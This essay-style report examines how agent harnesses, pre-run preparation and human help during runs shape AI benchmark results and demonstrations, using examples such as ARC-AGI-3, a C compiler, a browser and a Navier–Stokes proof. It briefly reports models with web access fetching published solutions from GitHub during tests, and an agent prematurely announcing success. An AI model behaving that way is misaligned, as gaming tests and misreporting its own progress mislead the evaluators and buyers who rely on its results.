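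The chip maker NVIDIA reported a larger jump in *NVIDIA AVO Reaches 100% on ARC-AGI-3*. AVO is an agent harness that NVIDIA first used to speed up programs for graphics chips. It has a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck. With Claude Opus 5, it completed all 183 levels of the public games. NVIDIA writes in the introduction that the project took the model "from a 30% model baseline to 100%", but later warns against attributing the difference to AVO, because the reasoning setting and the evaluation setup also changed. The games were different too, and NVIDIA did not test the effect of removing one component at a time.

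In September, the foundation itself tested a model both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Kept between actions | Notes that the model chooses to carry forward | The model's own reasoning state, in a form the foundation cannot read |
| Long conversations | The model has to decide what to preserve in its notes | Compaction |
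| Question it answers | How do models compare through one minimal interface? | How well does a model do with the memory features its maker designed for it? |

GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter, at different settings for how long the model reasons. At the highest setting in both, it scored 62.7 and 98.6 per cent. With reasoning turned off, it scored 35.2 and 96.7 per cent. The Provider Adapter result also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. The foundation now reports results from both.

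Many news outlets then compared Astra's 99.9 with Sol's 7.8, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had done the same, and gives the proper comparison as 62.7 against 7.8. But the headline overcorrects, because the high score needed both the new model and the better memory. Astra scored 62.7 without the adapter, while Sol scored only 38.3 on the public games with much the same help as the adapter provides.

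GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to score 100 per cent. It used a provider adapter to reach that score (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). In the Standard harness it scored 70.3, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

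| Model | Plain harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 100% in AVO, on different games |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% in the Provider Adapter |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% in the Provider Adapter |

Between the last two models, the score rose by 7.6 points in the plain harness but only 0.1 in the adapter, where it had no room to rise further. Scores in the plain harness may therefore still distinguish these models, while scores in the adapter no longer do. However, the foundation bases each score on a single run, so some of the 7.6 points may be luck.

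### What makes a harness fair?

OpenAI has a good case that the plain harness handicapped its model. It trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task, and ChatGPT and Codex do keep it, so a test that deletes the reasoning measures the model under conditions that users of those products never encounter. Using the same harness for every model also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The Decoder describes a disagreement over whether the foundation had accessed OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

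The foundation's reply is also reasonable. The Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself what to write down. However, testing this way partly measures how well a model takes notes.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests and co-founded the foundation, replied to OpenAI that a harness is not allowed if it is "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contains knowledge of the benchmark's format, according to The Decoder. General settings are acceptable if nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and they are "available to all API users", meaning every developer who pays to use the model. Chollet conceded that settings would then differ between companies, but accepted this as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

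In the clear cases, the conditions give the results Chollet would want. The Duke harness is unacceptable, while the Provider Adapter is acceptable because, as TNW notes, it uses documented features that any developer can call. AVO is harder to place. NVIDIA built it for other work, but several parts of its interface to the games came from VISTA, a harness for playing ARC-AGI-3. The interface also gives the model each screen as an exact grid of 64 by 64 characters. The makers of Strands Agents, an open-source kit for building agents, report a score of 99.95 per cent with Opus 5 and have published their code, so it meets the availability condition. Whether it meets the origin condition depends on what they added for the games.

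Origin is a weak criterion because it depends on a designer's history and motives, which outsiders can seldom check. It also doesn't account for how settings are selected. OpenAI's two settings are general, but its staff chose them after reading logs from this test. That isn't dishonest, and OpenAI uses both settings anyway. But a company with fifty general settings could try them all and keep the combination that scored best, and its choice would then reflect some knowledge of the test.

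A better check is whether the score carries over to games the designers have never seen, and the Duke harness failed it. The Provider Adapter scored its 99.9 per cent on the semi-private games, whereas AVO's result covers only the public ones. *Schema* (2026), another harness, also has only a public result: it cleared all 183 public levels with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and again with GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model that scored 13.3 per cent on those games in the plain harness clears every level in another, the harness contributes a great deal to the result, but the public games can't show whether it would also help on games its designers haven't seen.

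Chollet's line is for people who want to compare models, and a buyer has less use for it. The shop in Cork wants a harness full of knowledge about refunds. Tailoring misleads her only if the claim is broader than the tailoring, or if the company demonstrates one harness and sells another. (If people wrote the instructions inside a harness for one particular task, that is preparation as well.)

### Splitting a score between model and harness

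With several models and several harnesses, an evaluator can calculate how much of the variation in scores goes with each. Wang and colleagues write each score as a sum:

score = μ + α + β + γ + ε

The term μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect α is how far a model's average lies above or below μ, and the harness effect β is the same for a harness. The interaction γ is how much better or worse a particular pair does than its two effects predict. The last term, ε, is the variation between runs of the same pair.

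Here are four average scores, out of 100, that Yao and colleagues measured on 274 work tasks.

| | OpenCode | Goose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.0 | 71.5 | 71.25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.1 | 25.9 | 45.5 |
| Average | 68.05 | 48.7 | 58.4 |

1. Sol's average is 12.9 above the overall average and Qwen's is 12.9 below it. These are the model effects.
2. OpenCode's average is 9.7 above the overall average and Goose's is 9.7 below it. These are the harness effects.
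3. The effects predict that Sol in OpenCode will score 58.4 + 12.9 + 9.7, or about 81. It scored 71.0, so the interaction is −9.9. In a two-by-two table it has the same size in every cell, with alternating signs.
4. The squares of the three numbers are about 166, 94 and 99. As shares of their total, the model accounts for 46 per cent of the variation, the harness for 26 and the interaction for 28.

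Goose has a low average because Qwen does badly in it. Sol does slightly better in Goose than in OpenCode, so the average alone doesn't show that Goose is a poor harness. Each pair ran only once, so the 28 per cent is also partly due to chance.

The shares apply only to the table they were calculated from, and they change when the evaluator picks other models. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 in the Codex and OpenClaw harnesses, the same calculation on the same benchmark attributes 8 per cent to the model, 66 per cent to the harness and 26 per cent to the interaction between them. DeepSeek does better than GLM in Codex and worse in OpenClaw. Over all ten models and seven harnesses, the shares are about 51, 11 and 38 per cent, in the same order. Without Qwen, they are about 71, 11 and 17 per cent.

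How to count the interaction between the model and the harness is a choice. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the harness and the interaction together matter more than the model when agents do long tasks and the models are about equally capable. Wang and colleagues also include the interaction in the "harness share" they report. But the interaction depends on both the model and the harness, and someone who wanted to flatter the models could add it to their share instead, so it is better to report it separately.

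Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. In a locked-harness comparison, every model runs in the same harness. This gives a clean ranking, but only for that harness. In a factorial comparison, the evaluator varies both the model and the harness, using at least two of each, and keeps the tasks, computing environment, grading and stopping rules the same. ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness is locked. Publishing the adapter score beside it moves partway towards a factorial design, though each company's adapter may do something different.

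### Why the studies disagree

Five studies from 2026 try to measure the effect of the harness. The largest, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), ran eight models on 54 benchmarks. Each model ran both in Terminus-2, a harness that works with all of them, and in its developer's own product.

| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 similar models × 3 purpose-built harnesses; 100 programming tasks; 2 runs each | Variance between harnesses 7.8 times the variance between models |
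| Yao and colleagues | 10 models × 7 harnesses; 274 work tasks; 1 run each | Best and worst harness 5.0 to 9.5 points apart for nine models, 39.2 for the tenth |
| Shi and colleagues | 8 models of very different strength, each in 2 harnesses; 6,627 tasks; 3 runs each | Range between models 5.2 times the range between harnesses |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 models × 5 harnesses; 107 medical tasks; 3 runs each | Model 58% of the variance, harness 12%, interaction 12%, reruns 18% |
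| Liu and Han | 7 models × 3 finished products; 45 hard programming tasks, plus 447 others for four of the models; reruns of every model | Swapping the harness changes 13% of outcomes, an unchanged rerun also 13%, swapping the model 26% |

Zhang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues found harness effects of similar size in points, although their headline ratios seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues found differences of 8.5 to 13 points between their worst and best harness. Shi and colleagues estimated a range of 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly 9 points. The spread between the models differed far more. Zhang and colleagues chose three models that stood close together on a leaderboard, and these differed by 2.5 to 5 points in any one harness. Shi and colleagues included both GPT-5 nano and Claude Opus 4.6, and their models spanned 45 points, so a harness effect of 9 points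 is much smaller relative to the model spread in their study. The factor of 7.8 is also a ratio of variances; as a ratio of standard deviations, it would be 2.8.

The measured difference also depends on which harnesses are compared. The weakest harness in the study by Zhang and colleagues had no retries, no compression and no checks, while the strongest had all of these and could return to an earlier state after an error. Their experiment therefore measures the combined effect of those functions. Liu and Han compared three products that people use. The difference between two of them, Claude Code and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, averaged 0.2 points over four models on the larger set of tasks. On that set, they measured twelve differences, each between two harnesses running the same model, and eight were at most 5 points.

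Chance variation between runs can easily be mistaken for an effect of the harness. Liu and Han cite earlier work in which ten runs of one unchanged agent differed by up to 6 points. In the first run of their own study, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which would have passed a standard statistical test on its own. Over both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and not significant. Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, so they can't tell whether their smaller gaps are due to chance. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in the ranking of their models, but some of these depend on very small gaps. In one harness, GLM-5.1 leads Kimi K2.6 by half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

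Luck does not explain all the differences. Qwen3.8 scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two products, and cut-off replies are a likely reason. When Liu and Han raised the length limit, the model recovered some of the lost tasks, though too few to be sure. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

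Some apparent differences between harnesses come from how well they were connected to the test. Liu and Han mention a study by Zheng, Han and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection and 73.4 per cent with a full one.

The gap on ARC-AGI-3 is much larger than any of these averages, and the type of task probably explains part of it. In a programming task, an agent that has lost its reasoning can reread the code, which records its work. In a game with hidden rules, the player's discoveries exist only in its reasoning and notes. Liu and Han found no consistent advantage for Claude Code on programming tasks, even though it kept the model's reasoning in the history. Wang and colleagues found the largest harness effect, 25 per cent of the variance, on questions about patient histories too long for the model to read at once.

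The studies suggest that two competent general-purpose harnesses usually give similar success rates, and that large gaps have specific causes, such as lost memory or a mismatch with one model. Cost varies more. With one model, Liu and Han paid three to four times as much in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

### What the operating domain should say

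The harness is part of the agent, so an operating domain has to identify it as exactly as it identifies the model. A claim about the model alone needs a locked or factorial comparison, which a demonstration doesn't provide. The refund agent's domain names "harness 4.2", which is enough only if a buyer can look up what that version does. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" with seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability (what the harness logs), verification and governance. The refund agent's domain already covers governance and the stopping limits in its rows on permissions, human roles and budget. The remaining entries could look like this:

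| Part | Harness 4.2 |
|---|---|
| Memory | Keeps all messages, tool results and the model's reasoning until the request closes; carries nothing over to the next customer |
| Long histories | Above 60,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the model summarises all but the last ten steps |
| Tools | Order lookup, courier lookup, message to customer, refund; no internet access |
| Retries | Repeats a malformed tool call up to twice; asks the model to continue a reply that breaks off; never repeats a payment |
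| Checks | A program compares the amount with the order before each payment |
| Logs | Every message, tool call, retry and summary, with the time |
| Tested version | The November test used this harness with these settings |

Internet access needs a row because it can change what a test measures. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published solution from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in 71 per cent of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

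The last row matters most to a buyer, who should get the harness that produced the result. This is difficult because popular harnesses release more than two new versions a day, according to work that Liu and Han cite. A company can freeze the version for as long as it makes the claim, as the shop does, or repeat a fixed test at every update and compare the result with reruns of the old version. The test has to be large, because Liu and Han calculate that one with 45 tasks would miss a 13-point difference about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

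To measure how much the harness matters, an evaluator could test five models in each of five harnesses, with every pair attempting each task five times. She should choose the models beforehand and include two of nearly equal strength and one that is clearly weaker. One harness should be stripped down, one should keep only the model's own notes, one should use the settings each model's maker recommends, and two should be popular products. The tasks should be new, with 450 at each of three lengths. In one harness, she would also switch off memory, compaction, retries and checks one at a time. Without these extra tests, the experiment would take about 169,000 runs. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on roughly 300,000 runs, though longer tasks would cost more per run.

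She should then calculate the shares with and without the stripped-down harness. If the harness's share is still well above the variation between reruns without it, the choice of product matters and buyers should compare products. If the share falls to about that level, buyers mainly need to know that a harness has the basic functions and that these suit their model. The share seems more likely to stay high on long tasks where the agent has to remember what it has worked out, and to fall on tasks whose progress is visible in files.

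## How much of the result was prepared before the run began?

A company that buys the same model and harness it saw in a demonstration may still be unable to repeat the result, because people usually also prepare the task before the recording starts. Much of this preparation is ordinary good practice, so they seldom report it.

Each kind of preparation takes a different part of the work away from the agent. The office manager whose agent entered forty expense receipts could have done all six of these:

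| Preparation | What the agent no longer has to do | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a suitable problem | Decide what is worth doing, or recognise a case it can't handle | She takes out the three receipts in Japanese |
| Specifying it precisely | Work out what people want and ask about anything unclear | She lists the expense categories and what belongs in each |
| Supplying tests or a reference answer | Judge whether its work is right, and find the mistake if it isn't | She supplies the card statement, so the totals can be compared |
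| Cleaning the setting | Cope with damaged, missing or contradictory inputs | She scans every receipt flat |
| Arranging accounts | Register, prove who it is and obtain permission | She creates its login for the accounting system |
| Rehearsing | Meet a fault for the first time | She runs the same batch four times the day before |

Choosing the problem is the easiest of these preparations to overlook, because the rejected cases do not appear in the result. The agent entered all forty receipts it was given. If it would have failed on the three Japanese receipts removed before the run, its success rate on the original pile of 43 would have been 93 per cent.

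Of the things prepared before a run, a test can change the result most. An agent that succeeds one time in five will probably be right at least once in ten attempts, but without a reliable test it can't tell which attempt to submit. With one, it can keep trying until an attempt passes, so it is usually right instead of occasionally right, even though the model hasn't improved.

Preparation also differs in how often somebody has to repeat it. If the kitchenware shop in Cork spends 30 hours writing a program that checks product pages, and uses it on 1,000 pages, the preparation comes to under two minutes a page. If a clerk has to spend six minutes tidying each supplier's data sheet, 1,000 pages take 100 hours. A demonstration of one page looks the same in both cases. (The App Store experiment needed about eight hours of setup for one app, and a second app would presumably have needed much less.)

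Preparing an agent's task is fair, since people also get briefs, logins and training before they start a job. But a buyer has to supply the same preparation herself, which she can't do for some tasks.

### A compiler with a reference answer

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes how Carlini, a researcher at the company, had 16 agents write a compiler for the language C. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions that a processor can carry out. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and needed nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions over two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code, can build a working version of Linux for three families of processor, and passes 99 per cent of most compiler test suites.

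The harness was a short loop that started a new session whenever an agent finished the last one. The specification was also brief. It required the compiler to be compatible with GCC, a widely used free compiler, to use no outside libraries and to compile Linux. Carlini decided a few points of the internal design and left the rest to the agents.

Most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He collected existing test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs with the new compiler, and wrote tests to catch mistakes he saw the agents make. He also adapted the tests to the model. He kept their output to a few lines, because long output would crowd out other text the model needed, and put each error and its reason on one line so that a search would find both. Left alone, the agents would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast mode that ran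 1 or 10 per cent of them.

This worked while there were hundreds of separate failures to share out. Compiling Linux was one enormous task, and all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini's solution was to let GCC help find the faults:

1. A new test program compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler.
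2. If the resulting system worked, the fault was not in that selection.
3. If it failed, the program recompiled some of the selected files with GCC to narrow the search.
4. Each agent could then work on a different bug in a different file.

GCC could already compile every file correctly, so it served as a complete reference answer. A firm that wants software for a tax law passed last week has no such reference. It can write tests, but it can't replace half of its unfinished program with a working version to see which half is broken.

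Carlini added the comparison with GCC partway through the project. Near the end he built a stricter check, because the agents had begun to break old features whenever they added new ones. Both changes were preparation for later sessions if each session counts as a run, but they were large interventions if the run is the whole two weeks. Carlini writes that such teams work "without active human intervention", which fits the sessions better than the project. A claim about a long project therefore has to state when the run began and ended.

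Carlini had also rehearsed the task, in a sense, by giving it to earlier models in the Claude 4 series. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't build any large real project. So Carlini knew roughly where the difficulties lay, although the agents started from scratch. The $20,000 covers only the use of the model. Carlini calls it a fraction of what writing the compiler himself would have cost, but he doesn't say how many hours he spent on the tests, and a buyer would have to pay for those hours too.

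Carlini is open about the limits:

- One early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors needs very compact code. The agents' compiler produced over 60 kilobytes where Linux allows 32, so it calls GCC for that stage.
- The assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still faulty, and the demonstration video used GCC's.
- The compiler builds many projects but not all, and can't yet replace an ordinary compiler.
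- Its programs run less efficiently than GCC's do with every optimisation switched off.

He tried hard to fix several of these and mostly failed. He calls the work a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access. That rules out copying during the run, but the model may have learned from other compilers in training.

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, as Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He argued that AI automates the implementation of software, which makes design more important. The project fits that description, except that much of the human design went into the tests.

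### A browser "from scratch"

Cursor, which makes AI coding software, announced a similar project on 14 January 2026. Its agents had spent close to a week "building a web browser from scratch" and had written over a million lines of code. Chief executive Michael Truell posted that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without human intervention. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the post drew over 6 million views.

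The claim about the week seems accurate. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, said in an interview that once the system has its instructions, people can stop it but not steer it (highlights in Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). But Lin had been working towards that run since November. He chose a browser because it is complex but well specified, and because anyone can see on the screen how well it works. He put the official web standards in the project's folders for the agents to consult, and had the agents compare screenshots of their pages with a reference image.

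Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several attempts at building the harness. In the first, a single agent lost track of the work and announced success far too early. Next, agents with equal roles coordinated through a shared file, and twenty of them did about as much work as one to three. Another design gave a single agent so many duties that it stopped assigning work. The last design had planners that assigned tasks and workers that carried them out.

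Lin also changed the instructions as the project developed. An early request to implement the standards led agents to spend a lot of effort on rarely used features. He had assumed that pages would load at a reasonable speed, but had to state this explicitly and enforce it with time limits. The first version's basic structure was unsuitable for a full browser, which Lin blames on his specification. Each correction kept later runs from repeating the same mistake, but would not appear in a count of interventions.

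Programmers who downloaded the code soon found problems. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) got 34 errors instead of a working program, and couldn't find one version among the last 100 that compiled cleanly. Lin later wrote that requiring every change to be correct had slowed the agents badly, so he let them leave small errors for others to fix. He concluded that such a system needs a final clean-up before release, which the public code evidently hadn't had.

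After the complaints, Lin published a newer version that fixed the build problems. Simon Willison, an independent programmer, followed the new instructions and got a working browser window. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), he reports that Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from some unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, did not work because one of the agents had switched it off while others were still building that part of the browser.

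The claim that the project was built "from scratch" was harder to defend. On the forum Hacker News, nindalf pointed out that the project's list of outside libraries included code from Servo, an open-source browser engine that Mozilla started, for reading web pages and style sheets. In the same discussion, the developer of Taffy, a page-layout library, recognised his own code in the project. The JavaScript engine began as a copy of a parser that Lin had written earlier as a personal project.

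Some critics overstated the case when they concluded that the agents had merely combined existing parts. Another reader found that the code used Servo in only a few places, such as splitting up a page's text and matching style rules. Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, listed the parts that agents were building themselves, including most of the layout and the drawing of pages. Willison noticed that the errors on the screen were also evidence against the critics' conclusion, since a browser that wrapped a finished engine wouldn't have made them.

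Lin told Willison that he had never specified which parts the agents should write themselves. The agents had picked almost all of the libraries. A later run with a list of forbidden libraries corrected the problem. So the phrase in the headline was never a proper condition of the task, and nobody at Cursor seems to have checked it before publication. Under Carlini's stricter rule, agents could use only the programming language's own libraries, and he listed the places where the compiler still relied on GCC.

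| Preparation | C compiler | Browser |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | At the edge of what the model could do, with ready-made tests | Complex, well specified, and visible on the screen |
| Specification | Short, with a firm rule on libraries | Long public standards, but no rule on libraries at first |
| Tests and reference answers | Test suites, real programs and GCC | Reference images and the programming language's error checks |
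| Setting | A fresh, isolated workspace for each session | Large machines with tools to limit runaway programs |
| Access | Permission to run commands without asking; no internet | Permission to change the shared code |
| Rehearsal | The same task with earlier models | Several harness designs and sets of instructions |

The quality of the tests probably explains part of the difference between the results. A compiler either passes a test or fails it, but a browser can render a page that resembles the reference image even when its code is hard to maintain, and the agents had no test for maintainability. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo, called the browser's code "a tangle of spaghetti", and that the consultancy Software Improvement Group gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability.

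### From open instructions to a script

People can also specify how an agent should reach its goal. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they do. The agent had to choose 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train a model that answers questions about images. A fixed program trained the model on the agent's selection and returned its average score on eight benchmarks. The agent then revised its selection, ten times in all.

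Without any training on the pool, the model scored 28.8, and with all 665,000 examples it scored 37.1. A random 10,000 gave 31.9. The best selection method by human researchers that Kang and colleagues tried at this size gave 33.6. They ran Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.7, under five conditions:

| Condition | What the instructions added | Average score | Best score | Rounds that tried a new type of strategy |
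|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | Nothing beyond the task and its rules | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% |
| Data strategies | A list of general strategies to consider | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% |
| Research papers | Summaries of published methods, to use if helpful | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% |
| Self-research | A duty to write down evidence and a hypothesis before each change | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% |
| Adapt papers | A duty to choose a published method each round and adapt it | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% |

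With the open prompt, the agent did about as well as the best human method, but mostly by adjusting how many examples it took from each source. Optional advice changed its written plans more than its actions. It took a new approach only when it was required to adapt a published method. In the best session, its first five adaptations all scored below a random selection. The sixth used EL2N, which picks the examples that are hardest for the model, and scored 33.7. Three rounds later, the agent also removed the examples whose answers looked like noise and reached 34.9, compared with 34.5 for the best published method, which used ten times as many examples.

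This is modest evidence that heavier guidance raises performance. The average rose by only 0.3 points over the open prompt, while sessions under the same guidance varied by about 0.8. Heavier guidance also didn't always help. Requiring the agent to write hypotheses made its reasons more careful but lowered its scores. Kang and colleagues also point out that each heavier condition combined several requirements, so the experiment can't show which one made the difference.

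The argument about autonomy doesn't depend on how much guidance raises the score. An open task tests whether an agent can discover a method, while a heavily guided one tests whether it can carry out and adapt a method someone else discovered. If people choose the method, the agent may score higher because it has less to work out, but the score alone doesn't show that it also worked less autonomously.

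Kang and colleagues propose that researchers report results on a ladder of five rungs instead of giving a single number. These rungs are a proposal for reporting and don't match the five conditions of the experiment. For an agent that has to reduce returns at the Cork shop, they might look like this:

| Rung | What the shop tells the agent | What is left to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Open instruction | "Reduce the number of casserole dishes that customers send back" | Finding the causes, the methods and the remedy |
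| Broad prompt | Also to consider packaging, photographs and couriers | Devising a way to investigate each |
| Skill list | Also the names of some methods, such as comparing couriers' breakage rates | Choosing a method and working out how to apply it |
| Executable skill card | Also the steps of each method | Choosing a card and adapting it to the shop's data |
| Scripted pipeline | Exactly which figures to fetch, what to compare and which page to rewrite | Carrying out the steps |

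If the agent succeeds on the fourth rung but fails on the first, the shop knows that it needs an employee who understands returns. A vendor that demonstrated the fourth rung but advertised the first would hide this need.

Kang and colleagues come close to overstating autonomy when they write that their best-guided agent composed its strategy "without human design input". The agent did choose and combine the methods itself, but people had required it to adapt a published method in every round, and one of those methods, EL2N, comes from a 2021 paper by human researchers.

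The ladder covers only guidance about method. Carlini's agents would rank near the bottom because he told them little about how to write a compiler, but they had some of the most thorough tests of any project described here. Even Kang and colleagues' open prompt came with a fixed training program, a starter script and a score after every round. A project's rung is useful alongside a list of its other preparation, but can't replace that list.

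### What the 88 hours measure

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a smooth flow under a smooth outside force can "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that they used an unreleased model, which OpenAI describes as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", and that the work cost millions of dollars. Turning the proof into a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours.

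The proof is correct, but the origin of its method is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had been using a particular method on a related problem. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes problem after learning of this, and that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI would not tell him whether the model's training had involved users' data. The magazine reports that OpenAI has denied all the allegations.

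OpenAI does acknowledge a rumour. In its account, which Willison quotes at length, the effort began on 1 September after staff heard one that they later connected with Buckmaster and Alpöge. What the agents no longer had to do depends on how much reached them:

- If OpenAI heard only that somebody had solved such problems, the rumour helped it to choose. It made spending millions of dollars on a famously hard problem look like a better bet, but the agents still had to find the method and the proof.
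- If the people instructing the agents also knew the method, the agents were spared much of the search. They still had to make the method work for Navier–Stokes, which could be most of the labour.
- If the pair's prompts had been in the training data, the model could have started with part of the idea, even if nobody at OpenAI knew.

OpenAI's account fits the first of these, and the company denies Buckmaster's allegations. The 88-hour figure can't settle the question, because it covers only the time from the agents' launch to the proof and leaves out anything people or the model had learned earlier. Dated records of the agents' instructions and of the first message in which the method appears would be much better evidence.

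Even by OpenAI's account, the agents started with a great deal already prepared. The Clay Institute had published the problem in 2000, so nobody had to decide what would count as a solution. A computer can check a formal proof, much as tests can check a compiler. The agents could also choose a favorable version of the problem, since the official statement permits an outside force, although many experts think of the problem without one, as Scientific American points out.

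The 88 hours also don't cover everything OpenAI tried. Its agents produced about 300 billion tokens of text on all the problems they attempted, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison estimates that all of this text would have cost $15 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, the Navier–Stokes share would have cost about $6.5 million. A full account of the other attempts, which used the same model in the same week, would help show whether the 88 hours were typical or lucky.

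Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as "autonomous" and as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions can be true. The 88-hour figure measures how fast a very large group of agents can search for a proof once people have chosen the problem and paid for the search. It doesn't measure how long the agents would have needed to choose the problem themselves, or how much they relied on earlier human work.

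### From a famous proof to ordinary work

Little office work arrives this well prepared. Suppose a research group asks the model that produced the proof to write three of the group's ordinary reports, and an editor rejects all three because the main result is hard to find.

Preparation would explain only part of the contrast with Navier–Stokes. The writer of a report has to decide what matters in order to pick out the main finding, whereas a precise problem statement has already settled that. The writer also has to judge their own work, which an agent with a proof checker doesn't have to do.

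Three rejections would show that a model can solve a Millennium Prize Problem and still fail at a research group's everyday work, but not how much of the gap is due to preparation, because the two cases would differ in other ways too. OpenAI used thousands of agents and a budget that few employers would approve for an ordinary report. It needed one success on one problem, while an employer needs steady quality. The reports would also come with some preparation, since somebody had to choose the topics and write them down.

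An evaluator could measure how much the preparation contributed by changing only the preparation. She could have the same model write the same reports on the same budget, first with only what the group's staff would receive, then with a list of the questions each report must answer, and then with both the list and a program that checks the report's figures. If the editor accepted the reports written with the list, the model's main weakness would be deciding what matters, and a buyer could make up for that with an hour of an expert's time per report. If the reports still fell short with both the list and the program, better preparation of this kind would not be enough. She could run the opposite test on the compiler by taking away GCC, then the test suites, and recording how far the agents got each time.

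## How much work do people do while the agent runs?

A buyer who copies all of a demonstration's preparation may still get worse results, because people may also have helped during the run. Launch announcements often omit this help, and the few that mention it rarely quantify it.

Suppose the kitchenware shop in Cork buys another agent to phone courier companies about lost parcels. A clerk is on call in case it gets stuck, and she can help it in three ways.

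| Kind of help | What the clerk does | Who makes the call |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Tells the agent, while the courier waits, that the tracking number starts with the depot's code | The agent |
| Teleoperation | Types every sentence, which the agent's synthetic voice reads aloud | The clerk, through the agent |
| Takeover | Rings the courier herself and enters the result where the agent would have entered it | The clerk, without the agent |

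The first two follow J3016's distinction between advising a car and driving it remotely. Takeover matters more for software agents than for cars, because a person can often do an agent's whole task by other means and the customer receives the same confirmation either way. A takeover is silent if nobody tells the customer about it.

Each kind of help needs a different amount of staff. An adviser can serve many agents in turn. Teleoperation occupies one person for as long as it lasts, and that person has to react quickly. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on American self-driving companies from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A courier would tolerate a longer delay than that, but not a clerk who types slowly. Takeover doesn't need a fast connection, but it takes as much of the clerk's time as doing the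 job without an agent.

### Four rates

The shop could report the clerk's work in four ways:

- Interventions per task: all interventions divided by all tasks.
- Share of tasks touched: tasks with at least one intervention divided by all tasks.
- Human minutes per task: the time people spent helping divided by all tasks.
- Staff per running agent: people on duty divided by agents running at the same time.

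In this invented record of one week, one agent handles 200 calls and one clerk is on duty for 40 hours. Without the agent, each call would take the clerk 12 minutes.

| What happened | Calls | Interventions | Clerk's minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Advice, twice per call | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Teleoperation | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Takeover | 15 | 15 | 180 |
| Total | 200 | 80 | 240 |

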